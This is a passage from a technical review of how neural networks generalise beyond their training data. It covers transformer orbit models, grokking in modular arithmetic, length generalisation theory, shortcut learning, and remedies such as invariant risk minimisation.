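The larger test was also partly unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star barely does, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The orbit alone therefore gives little information about the planet's mass, one of the three quantities in the force formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The test on our own solar system largely avoids it because they rescaled each planet's forces to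 have a maximum of 1. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. It again did poorly on the probe, and PySR returned m₁/eʳ, so the missing mass is unlikely to be the only cause of the failure.

A smaller test used three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in an orbit and the force at 10 of 450 points in time, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were also poor.

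### Changes that produced a force representation

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three features of the transformer's design and training. One is that Vafa and colleagues had represented coordinates as if they were words. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random vector, which training then adjusted. Before training, the vectors of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins. Liu and colleagues found that, even after training, the best linear map from the vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. When a circular orbit was plotted using this map, it appeared as four blurred clouds.

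In smaller experiments on sine waves, they found that the unexplained part of the map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of data. Using ten times as many bins therefore requires about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a deal breaker, because computing gravity requires accurate distances. That seems too strong, since the transformer's own predictions of position were extremely accurate. Later layers must have recovered the positions in some form, even if the initial vectors represented them poorly.

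Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map, but it leads to the second problem, that errors accumulate. The network feeds each prediction back in as input, so a small mistake can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong positions. With a suitable amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried. Without noise, numerical coordinates could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found bins better.

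Even with both changes, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues also shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use. They measured how well a linear function of the network's internal activity could recover the force and the parameters of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
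| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. With a long context, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. With a context of two, the simplest way to predict is to use the force. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions relative to the sun and δ is the time between them, then for small δ

next position ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − δ²·GM·r₁/|r₁|³.

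This is the rule for constant velocity plus a correction for gravity, where M is the mass of the sun.

These results don't show that the short-context network would pass the tests that the original transformer failed. Vafa and colleagues measured what a network learns from a few examples of a new task, while Liu and colleagues measured which quantities a linear function can recover from its activity. A linear function can sometimes recover a quantity that the network doesn't use, though it is hard to see how a network given only two positions could predict orbits accurately without computing something close to the force.

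### Would the force-based network extrapolate better?

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force law would be far more reliable outside its training data than one that fits ellipses, but they did not test this. Their test used orbits like those in training, and longer contexts gave lower errors.

They attribute this to noise, which affects a fit to many points less. If each recorded position has an independent error of size σ, then 2r₁ − r₀ has an error of √5·σ, or about 2.2σ, and the next prediction builds on that result. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out much of the error.

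Whether the force-based network would do better on unfamiliar orbits probably depends on what is unfamiliar about them. For example, a comet could pass the sun too fast to stay in orbit. In the units that Liu and colleagues use, a planet at distance 1 in the training data never moves faster than about 1.22, and anything faster than 1.41 at that distance escapes. The comet's path is not an ellipse, so there is no correct ellipse to fit. But the force depends only on position, and the comet may pass through distances that are common in training. If the network computes the formula above, the comet's high speed affects only the linear part.

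A distant planet is a different case because the training orbits reach a distance of at most 3.6. At 7.2, the true force is a quarter as strong as at 3.6, but a network that has learned the 1/r² curve only up to 3.6 could extend it beyond that distance in many ways.

A change in the sun's mass would also cause prediction errors. Every orbit in the data of Liu and colleagues has the same GM, so the network can treat it as a constant. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not its acceleration, so they can't determine the sun's mass. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of our sun, so a network would need at least three positions to determine the next one.

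### Is an ellipse simpler than a force?

Ellipse fitting is a compact solution, far from memorising. For a fixed solar mass, four numbers describe a planet's orbit and its place on it: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the time when the planet is closest to the sun. A position and a velocity in two dimensions also take four numbers, so the two descriptions have states of the same size.

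Newton's force law is short, but a program has to apply it in many small steps to predict a planet's position far ahead. Describing the orbit as an ellipse lets the program calculate the position at any future time directly, but it also needs a rule for how quickly the planet moves along the curve. The force law is probably simpler if we count the length of the program, and the ellipse may be simpler if we count the steps in a long forecast.

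The ellipse parameters are also latent variables of these datasets, because both teams' simulators chose the size and elongation of each orbit at random. Vafa and colleagues then calculated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a body's position on its ellipse at each time. A network that recovers those parameters has a world model by the definition of Zhang and colleagues, even though it isn't the one a physicist would want.

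Forces also explain comets, tides and falling apples, while ellipses explain only orbits. Both teams pretrained their orbit models on orbit prediction alone. This resembles the theorem that a shared representation never reduces total complexity when there is only one task, although that theorem concerns binary variables and measures complexity by degree. Training on several kinds of motion might therefore lead models to learn forces without any restriction on context, but neither team tried it.

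### How much physics the added biases supply

A 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues cite, had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data by building more physics into the model. Its graph neural network had Newton's laws of motion in its architecture, so it only had to learn the force.

Liu and colleagues supply much less prior knowledge. They represent positions as numerical coordinates, which lets the network treat nearby positions as similar, and they add noise during training so that it tolerates small errors. Neither assumption is specific to gravity. Limiting the context to two positions is a stronger assumption, because it implies that the law of motion is a second-order differential equation, in which position and velocity determine acceleration. The network still has to find how the force varies with distance, but it is given the form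 of the law, and finding that form was a large part of Newton's achievement.

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew that Newtonian mechanics has this form, not because of anything in the data. Someone who didn't know the law and selected the context length by prediction error on held-out orbits would have kept the longer context and the network that fits ellipses.

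## Experiments on arithmetic, formal rules and programs

An orbit has at least two good descriptions, and noise makes it hard to tell which one a network uses. In arithmetic and formal languages, by contrast, an exact rule generates the data, and experimenters can check every answer. Memorising and rule-finding also appear as separate stages of training in these tasks.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues discovered grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. They had trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, for example, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

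DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, repeated the experiment with small transformers, training them on 20% of the 113² = 12,769 possible additions. A lookup table for the 2,554 training answers takes about 17,400 bits, much more than a short program for addition.

Several studies that He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) cite in *Learning to grok* found that networks solve modular addition with sines and cosines. The idea is to place each number x on a circle, x/113 of a full turn from the start, and to add numbers by adding their angles. The numbers 100 and 50 add up to 150/113 of a turn, which is the same point as 37/113. A network can add angles with the identity

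cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which works for every pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training data. Aguilar and colleagues had to supply sines and cosines by hand to make their networks extrapolate a sine curve, but here the networks found them during training.

DeMoss and colleagues measured the complexity of trained networks by compressing them. Most of the information in the raw weights is random noise left over from initialisation and training, so they first rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed tolerance. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard program, and used the file size as an upper bound on complexity. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, complexity rose while the network memorised, peaked, and fell as it began to generalise.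 Networks trained without regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage complex solutions) stayed complex and never generalised.

This control doesn't prove that compression causes generalisation, because the regularisation could affect both. Part of the fall in complexity is also unsurprising, since the regularisation included a penalty designed to make the weights more compressible. The timing of the fall is more informative, and other measures show roughly the same timing. In *Grokking as Compression* (2023), a measure of how nonlinear a network is fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation on three tasks. The effective degree that Zhang, Li and colleagues tracked peaked around the time generalisation began.

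DeMoss and colleagues connect their complexity measure to a theorem that bounds test error by training error plus a term that grows with complexity. With 2,554 examples, a network would have to compress to less than a kilobyte for this bound to rule anything out, and none of their networks compressed that far. The theorem also covers only new examples from the training distribution.

The usual grokking test has the same limit, because the experimenters choose the training pairs at random from all possible pairs. Each of the 113 numbers appears about 23 times on each side of the plus sign, so the test detects memorisation but requires only in-distribution generalisation.

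### Leaving out whole tasks

He and colleagues made a harder test by holding out entire tasks. Each task is a function

z = ax + by (mod 29)

with its own hidden pair of coefficients a and b, which gives 841 possible tasks. A transformer receives up to 32 examples of x, y and z and has to predict each z without being told the coefficients. The researchers trained it on some of the tasks and then tested it on others.

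Six-layer transformers trained on few tasks could at best handle new values of x and y for those tasks. When trained on about 256 tasks or more, they could solve new tasks, but their accuracy on the training tasks fell as they gained this ability. He et al. interpret this as a change of method, from recognising a memorised task to working out the answer from the examples.

They identified two such methods. Suppose the hidden task is z = 3x + 5y, and the prompt shows that (1, 2) gives 13.

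- Ratio matching looks for an example that is a multiple of the new input. The input (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so the answer is 2 × 13 = 26. A single example solves only 29 of the 841 possible inputs this way.
- Modular regression combines several examples. If the prompt also shows that (1, 0) gives 3, then (3, 2) is (1, 2) plus twice (1, 0), and the answer is 13 + 2 × 3 = 19.

In principle, modular regression needs only two examples with different ratios. Four-layer transformers used ratio matching with few examples, but with around ten they used modular regression, which gave them nearly perfect accuracy on new tasks. Two-layer transformers kept using ratio matching and did worse.

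The general solution did not always last. When six-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks, their accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued, apparently because they had enough capacity to go back to memorising. He et al. used strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, but this did not prevent the decline. Training on more tasks did.

Success also depended on how the training data was prepared. He and colleagues chose training tasks in groups of four that shared coefficients and gave every task equal space in each batch. When they sampled batches at random, the models learned none of the tasks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which uses the same family of tasks, likewise varies one coefficient at a time so that a model can build on what it has already learned. The new tasks use coefficients from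 the same range as the old ones, so they test new combinations rather than numbers larger than any in training.

### Longer inputs

Length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training, is a clearer case of extrapolation. The lowest-degree solution often fails at it, as Abbe and colleagues proved for products of many variables. Transformers still succeed on some tasks, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which ones.

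Zhou and colleagues start from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can compute. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops or branches, because a transformer applies a fixed number of layers however long the input is. It also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. This resembles Solomonoff induction with a language chosen to suit transformers.

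They tested the conjecture on seven tasks:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
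| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | No | Failure |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | No | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |

The two copying tasks show why the language matters. A transformer can copy a string with no repeated symbols by finding the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and outputting the one that followed it. If symbols repeat, there are many earlier occurrences, so it has to track exact positions. In an ordinary programming language, the same short program would copy both kinds of string. The training data also needed variety, since a model trained to count using sequences of a single length did not generalise to other lengths.

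The conjecture also suggested how to fix some failures. For addition, Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits and had the transformer write the answer from right to left, so that each carry depended only on the digits just processed. Most models trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. For parity, they had the model write down the running result at each step, and every model trained up to length 40 was perfect at length 50. But intermediate steps lowered accuracy at finding the most frequent symbol, where they made the required program longer.

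*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) tests transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. These models generalise to longer inputs better than the baselines on copying, parity and addition.

In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, program length predicted the result better than degree did. The target was 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1, and the last five bits were always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit ignores those five bits, as Chen and colleagues explain for inputs that never vary. But the transformer classified every test input correctly, including those with a 0 among the last five bits. One line of RASP-L can search the whole input for a 0, and skipping the last five bits would make the program longer.

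The conjecture's main weakness is that nobody can reliably find the shortest RASP-L program for a task. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by whether they could write a simple program for each, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. They found a long program for adding numbers in the usual left-to-right order with labelled digits, and transformers learned this task once the training data included enough long carries.

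### Theorems about length

C-RASP, a related language based on counting, avoids some of this vagueness. Its programs count how many earlier positions satisfy a condition and compare the counts, for example to check whether a string has more a's than b's. Researchers can prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have such a program. In their experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs on the tasks that had one and failed on those that did not.

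The proof relies on what *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls an idealised learning model. The proof considers a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs and shows that they eventually settle on one algorithm. It doesn't establish that gradient descent finds the algorithm, or how long the training inputs have to be.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* gives an explicit training length that is sufficient for a restricted family of two-layer programs. This length is at most T raised to a power proportional to K, where T measures the precision of a program's numbers and K is its number of attention heads. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for all C-RASP programs. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any two programs are equivalent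 by comparing them on every string up to that length, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for all C-RASP programs. A smaller class, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, has a computable bound, but it grows exponentially.

The most complete results are for regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. Parity has no such program, and neither does the flip-flop, a task that requires remembering the most recent instruction to store a value. The language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the language of strings built from ab and aabb does not.

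Yang and colleagues then trained transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly for the others. This strongly supports the theory, but the graphs show the best successful run for each language, and the researchers chose the model settings by accuracy on the longest test strings. The results therefore show what transformers can learn under favourable conditions, not what a typical training run produces. The transformers also had no position embeddings, which most transformers in practical use have.

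### Prompts that break a rule

A test input can also be outside the training range by breaking a rule that every training example follows. Reizinger and colleagues studied the language of strings such as aabb, in which the a's come first and are followed by an equal number of b's. When a prompt had the letters in the wrong order, a transformer often still completed it with equal numbers of a's and b's. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended this test to six languages and several architectures. Each language combines two rules, and each prompt breaks one of them but can still be completed in a way that satisfies the other.

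The table shows how often the completed string satisfied the unbroken rule. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. The xLSTM is a newer version of the LSTM, and Mamba also carries information forward in an internal state.

| Unbroken rule (broken rule) | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's (starts with b) | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
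| Even number of a's (b's before a's) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Equal a's and b's (a's before b's) | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Nested square brackets (nested round brackets) | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's (alphabetical order) | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Paired square brackets (paired round brackets) | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

The transformer did best on three languages and close to best on the last, but it did worst on the two that require parity. It broke the parity rule on most ordinary prompts from those languages, so it had not learned the rule in the first place. An LSTM can track parity by flipping one bit of memory at each a, which makes parity a short program for an LSTM but not for a transformer. The two architectures still had almost the same test loss on the first language (0.276 and 0.277). The accuracies somewhat overstate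 how well every architecture did, because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest value from each run.

They also ask how an ideal learner should complete a prompt that has zero probability under the training distribution. Conditional probability is undefined for such a prompt because it would require dividing by zero. They adapt Solomonoff induction by treating each candidate program as a list of predictions for every possible prompt, including those with zero probability. The learner updates the programs' weights on the training data but not on the prompt, then averages their predictions as usual.

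Like the original, the proposal is uncomputable, and Mészáros and colleagues argue only informally that it leads to rule extrapolation. A program that ends the string whenever a rule is broken might be as short as one that continues to balance the letters, and no amount of training data could distinguish them.

Their evidence for a simplicity bias comes from the order in which a transformer learned the rules for strings such as aabb. It first favoured all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later the subset with equal numbers of each letter. This fits a preference for simple rules, but the ordering rule is also easier to satisfy by chance (36% compared with 11%), which could explain why the transformer learned it first.

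### Writing programs for new data

In these experiments, researchers had to infer a network's program from its behaviour, but in *Beyond the Training Distribution* the network outputs a program. A transformer receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the formula that produced them, using at most six operations such as addition, sine and square root. The researchers generated about seven million such formulas and trained the transformer on one million of them.

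The researchers arranged the formulas in two ways, by the shape of the curve each one produces and by the structure of its code. When they changed only how densely the training data covered each region, training on a sample varied in both curve shape and code structure gave about 19% accuracy on every test set. Training on a sample varied only in curve shape gave 30.5% on matching test sets but about 10% on the others.

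For extrapolation, the training set contained only formulas within a certain distance of the centre of each arrangement, and the test set contained the outer 20%. A test counts as solved if any of the model's attempts matches all 1,000 outputs.

| Test formulas | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour inside training range | 13.1% | 29.0% | 35.9% |
| Behaviour outside training range | 13.1% | 30.0% | 36.6% |
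| Structure inside training range | 18.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Structure outside training range | 13.0% | 25.9% | 30.5% |

New behaviour did not reduce accuracy, presumably because familiar pieces of code can produce unfamiliar curves. New structure reduced accuracy by a relative 30% with one attempt and 27% with ten. Extra attempts helped with both familiar and unfamiliar structures, but the accuracy gap between them grew from 5.8 to 11.1 percentage points. Larger models did not close this gap, and each further improvement in accuracy required multiplying the amount of computation.

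Some of the loss may have occurred because the outer formulas are harder to write, not because they are unfamiliar. However, when the test and training distributions differed, the formulas the models got right were on average closer to training examples than those they got wrong. Every correct answer was a short program, but the models' ability to find it still seemed to depend on having seen similar programs.

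## Experiments where the simplest solution is a shortcut

Networks that learned modular addition became simpler as they found the correct rule. In many other datasets, the simplest rule that fits is a shortcut, and a simplicity bias leads the network to learn the shortcut instead.

### Early demonstrations

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images arranged the same way, but it did no better than guessing once position no longer predicted shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller, so nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

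They also describe a real case in which a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict fairly well from how common pneumonia was there.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which one feature was simpler than the others, measured by the number of cuts needed to separate the labels. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label. The first number was at least 0.1 for positive examples and at most −0.1 for negative ones, so one cut separated them. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the label, but its values fell into five bands that alternated between positive and negative, so separating them took four cuts.

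Shah and colleagues tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling some of them across the test examples. Shuffling the first number reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all the others at once had no effect. Networks trained without the first number could still use the others well. The researchers found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck. The networks ignored the vehicles, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on vehicles alone. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed this.

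Shah and colleagues then made the simple number unreliable. In 10% of examples it fell in a middle region where it carried no information, so no rule based on it alone could be right more than 95% of the time. The other numbers, now with seven bands each, still determined the label exactly. The networks still did not use them, and scored about 95% on new examples from the training distribution. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the ambiguous examples.

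These datasets show how strong the bias can be, but not how often it causes failures in practice. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early studies used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition.

### How the preferred rule depends on the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut. They model the network as a learner that minimises

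bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples. The excess is how many more bits it takes to encode each label with this rule than with the best possible predictor. This is the two-part code L(H) + L(D | H), averaged over datasets, without the randomness in the labels that no rule could predict.

Suppose the learner can choose between three rules. For the X-rays, the shortcut might use only the hospital's token, the robust rule would look for signs of pneumonia, and the longest rule would combine those signs with everything that identifies the hospital. With made-up but reasonable costs, the totals in bits are:

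| Rule | Length | Excess per example | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Every environmental cue | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The robust rule is 900 bits longer than the shortcut but encodes each example in 0.4 fewer bits, so it gives a shorter total once N exceeds 900/0.4 = 2,250. The rule that uses every cue is another 4,000 bits longer and encodes each example in a further 0.1 fewer bits, so it gives the shortest total once N exceeds 4,000/0.1 = 40,000. The learner selects the robust rule only when the number of examples is between those two values.

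There may be no such interval. If the robust rule took more than 4,020 bits to describe, it would never give the shortest total description, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environmental cues at N = 9,800.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested this account on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image belonged to one of two environments and could contain three features:

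- The shape of the digit determined the label, except that the researchers could flip a fraction of the labels at random.
- The colour depended on the label and the environment. Red meant "5 or higher" in one environment and "below 5" in the other.
- The watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the edge of the image, identified the environment. Each environment had its own set of random patterns.

Colour and watermark together reveal the label exactly, but to use them a network has to memorise every pattern.

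In the first set-up there was no watermark, and three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit was always right. The networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when they were plentiful. In the second set-up the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit to 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermark patterns per environment. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks learned the watermarks.

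To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues shuffled the features the rule didn't use and trained new networks on larger and larger samples. They tested each network on the next block of examples and added up how far its loss was above the final network's, over all the examples. For example, if the loss is 0.6 bits per example above its final level for the first 1,000 examples, 0.2 bits above for the next 1,000, and at its final level after that, the estimated length is 800 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it quickly.

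Across many versions of the task, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which the trained networks switched. Networks stopped using colour with less data when it was less reliable, and needed more data to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. The main difference was that the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. This is probably because the theory considers only rules that use separate features, whereas a real network can mix them.

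The close match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the rule lengths came from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The theory can predict which feature will win from how quickly a network learns each one separately, but not yet from a description of the features alone. The experiments also used only small networks and simple images, because estimating each length required training many networks from scratch.

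The account also fits the results of Shah and colleagues. When every feature predicts the label perfectly, none has any excess, so the simplest one gives the shortest description however much data there is. In the version with the unreliable number, using the bands would save 0.1 bits per example on average. But a network that is still guessing loses one bit per example, and those losses count towards the length of the rule. The networks might therefore need roughly ten times as much data to switch to the bands as they need to learn the bands alone.

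### Why the best predictor can fail after a shift

The process that generated the training data is not always the simplest good predictor of it. In the coloured images, the digit determines the label, and the colour depends on the label. Yet with enough data, colour and watermark together predict the label better than the digit does, because they also indicate which labels the researchers flipped.

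The rule that uses colour and watermark accurately describes how the training images were made, but it fails in a new environment because that part of the process has changed. Recovering more of the generating process can therefore make extrapolation worse, unless the learner also knows which parts will stay the same. The theorem of Ge and colleagues assumes that the true model is the simplest of the best-fitting models. In the second set-up, the digit rule is not among the best-fitting models, so the theorem doesn't apply.

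More data helped in the first set-up but hurt in the second. Accuracy on ordinary test images would improve in both cases, so it can't reveal that a network has started to rely on environmental cues. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could keep a network using the robust rule, but choosing the right limit would require a test outside the training distribution.

### More varied training data

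The most direct remedy is to include examples in which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut in the table had an excess of 0.9 bits instead of 0.5, the robust rule would overtake it at 1,125 examples instead of 2,250.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many training examples must rule out a shortcut before an agent stops using it. They rewarded a simulated mouse for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as looking for cheese. When the mazes were chosen at random, the agent kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of them. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

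They also tried training more often on mazes with high regret, meaning that the agent's reward was far below the best possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so this method selects the informative mazes automatically. All versions worked in the corner task when 1% of mazes were informative. The best version, which calculated regret exactly, worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative. When it had to estimate regret from experience instead, it did worse than random selection in a harder task with keys and chests. If no training maze separates the two goals, the method helps only if it can create one, for example by moving the cheese.

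*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that fine-tuning on more kinds of misleading correlation improved accuracy on kinds the models had not seen. But the fine-tuned models were less accurate on ordinary images, possibly because they had learned new shortcuts.

### Invariance penalties

If the training data come from several known environments, a learner can look for rules that work equally well in all of them. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), multiplies the model's output by a number w and minimises the sum over environments of

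loss + λ · (derivative of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The derivative is zero if rescaling the model's predictions would not improve them in that environment. Suppose a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that gives the word's answer a probability of 80% is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. If a feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in every environment, a model that gives its answer a probability of 80% incurs no penalty.

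Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three text-classification tasks, each with three types of shortcut. After the shortcut was reversed, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked. IRM also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. When the researchers reversed that correlation, average accuracy was 78.8% with IRM and 43.4% without it.

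The method worked less well when the shortcut carried some meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. In all these experiments they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so the results may not hold for networks trained in full.

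They had also built the environments so that the shortcut was stronger in some than in others. Natural environments may not differ in this way. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ordinary training.

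Theory supports the view that differences between environments matter more than their number. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the misleading features don't vary between environments, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable ones. In one of the paper's models, doubling the variation cuts the data required to about a quarter. The paper also proves, assuming a certain search problem is hard, that in some cases the data are enough to identify the stable feature but no fast algorithm can find it.

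IRM also can't remove every environmental cue. In the second set-up with coloured digits, colour and watermark together give the right label in both environments. A network that uses them has almost no loss in either, so its penalty is also close to zero. The penalty discourages the colour shortcut, whose reliability varies between environments, but not a rule complex enough to identify each environment and adjust to it.

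### Weakening the simplicity bias

Another approach is to change the network so that it no longer prefers the simplest feature. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, did this by learning the activation function. They held the function fixed while training a network, measured the network's error on validation data, adjusted the function to reduce that error, and repeated the process.

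They tested the method on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either part was enough to predict which of ten classes the image belonged to. An ordinary ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A learned activation function made the network rely more on the photograph. But accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained without the shortcut, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on digits. The method also needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the class, so its users had to know the shortcut in advance and have data without it.

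A weaker simplicity bias did help on other tasks, including many tabular datasets. For modular addition, the learned activation function resembled a sine wave, and the network generalised about ten times faster than one with ReLUs. On standard image classification, though, the method learned a function very close to a smooth ReLU, which suggests that the usual bias already suits those tasks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) extends the approach to transformers and reports a clear improvement on a copying task.

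Weakening the simplicity bias can also be the wrong choice. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, strengthened it in versions of CLIP by using smoother activation functions before fine-tuning. For one version, accuracy on a shifted set of small images rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, but accuracy under an attack that makes small alterations chosen to fool the network fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. The best strength depended on the task and the architecture. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that training with a large learning rate can make networks both more compressible and less reliant on shortcuts.

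One could also make the robust rule shorter instead of weakening the preference for short rules. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data does this, because the network has already learned part of the rule, though they did not test pretrained networks. If pretraining reduced the robust rule in the table from 1,000 bits to 300, the learner would switch to it from the shortcut at 500 examples instead of 2,250. But pretraining could also shorten rules that use environmental cues. If it also reduced the longest rule from 5,000 bits to 2,000, the learner would switch from the robust rule to the longest one at 17,000 examples instead of 40,000.

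## Evidence from large pretrained models

When researchers train a small network, they know what the training data contain and can test the network on something else. Large pretrained models learn from vast collections of text, code and images, and their developers often don't disclose what is in them, so it is hard to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution. If such a model answers an unusual question correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have included something very similar.

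### Success through coverage

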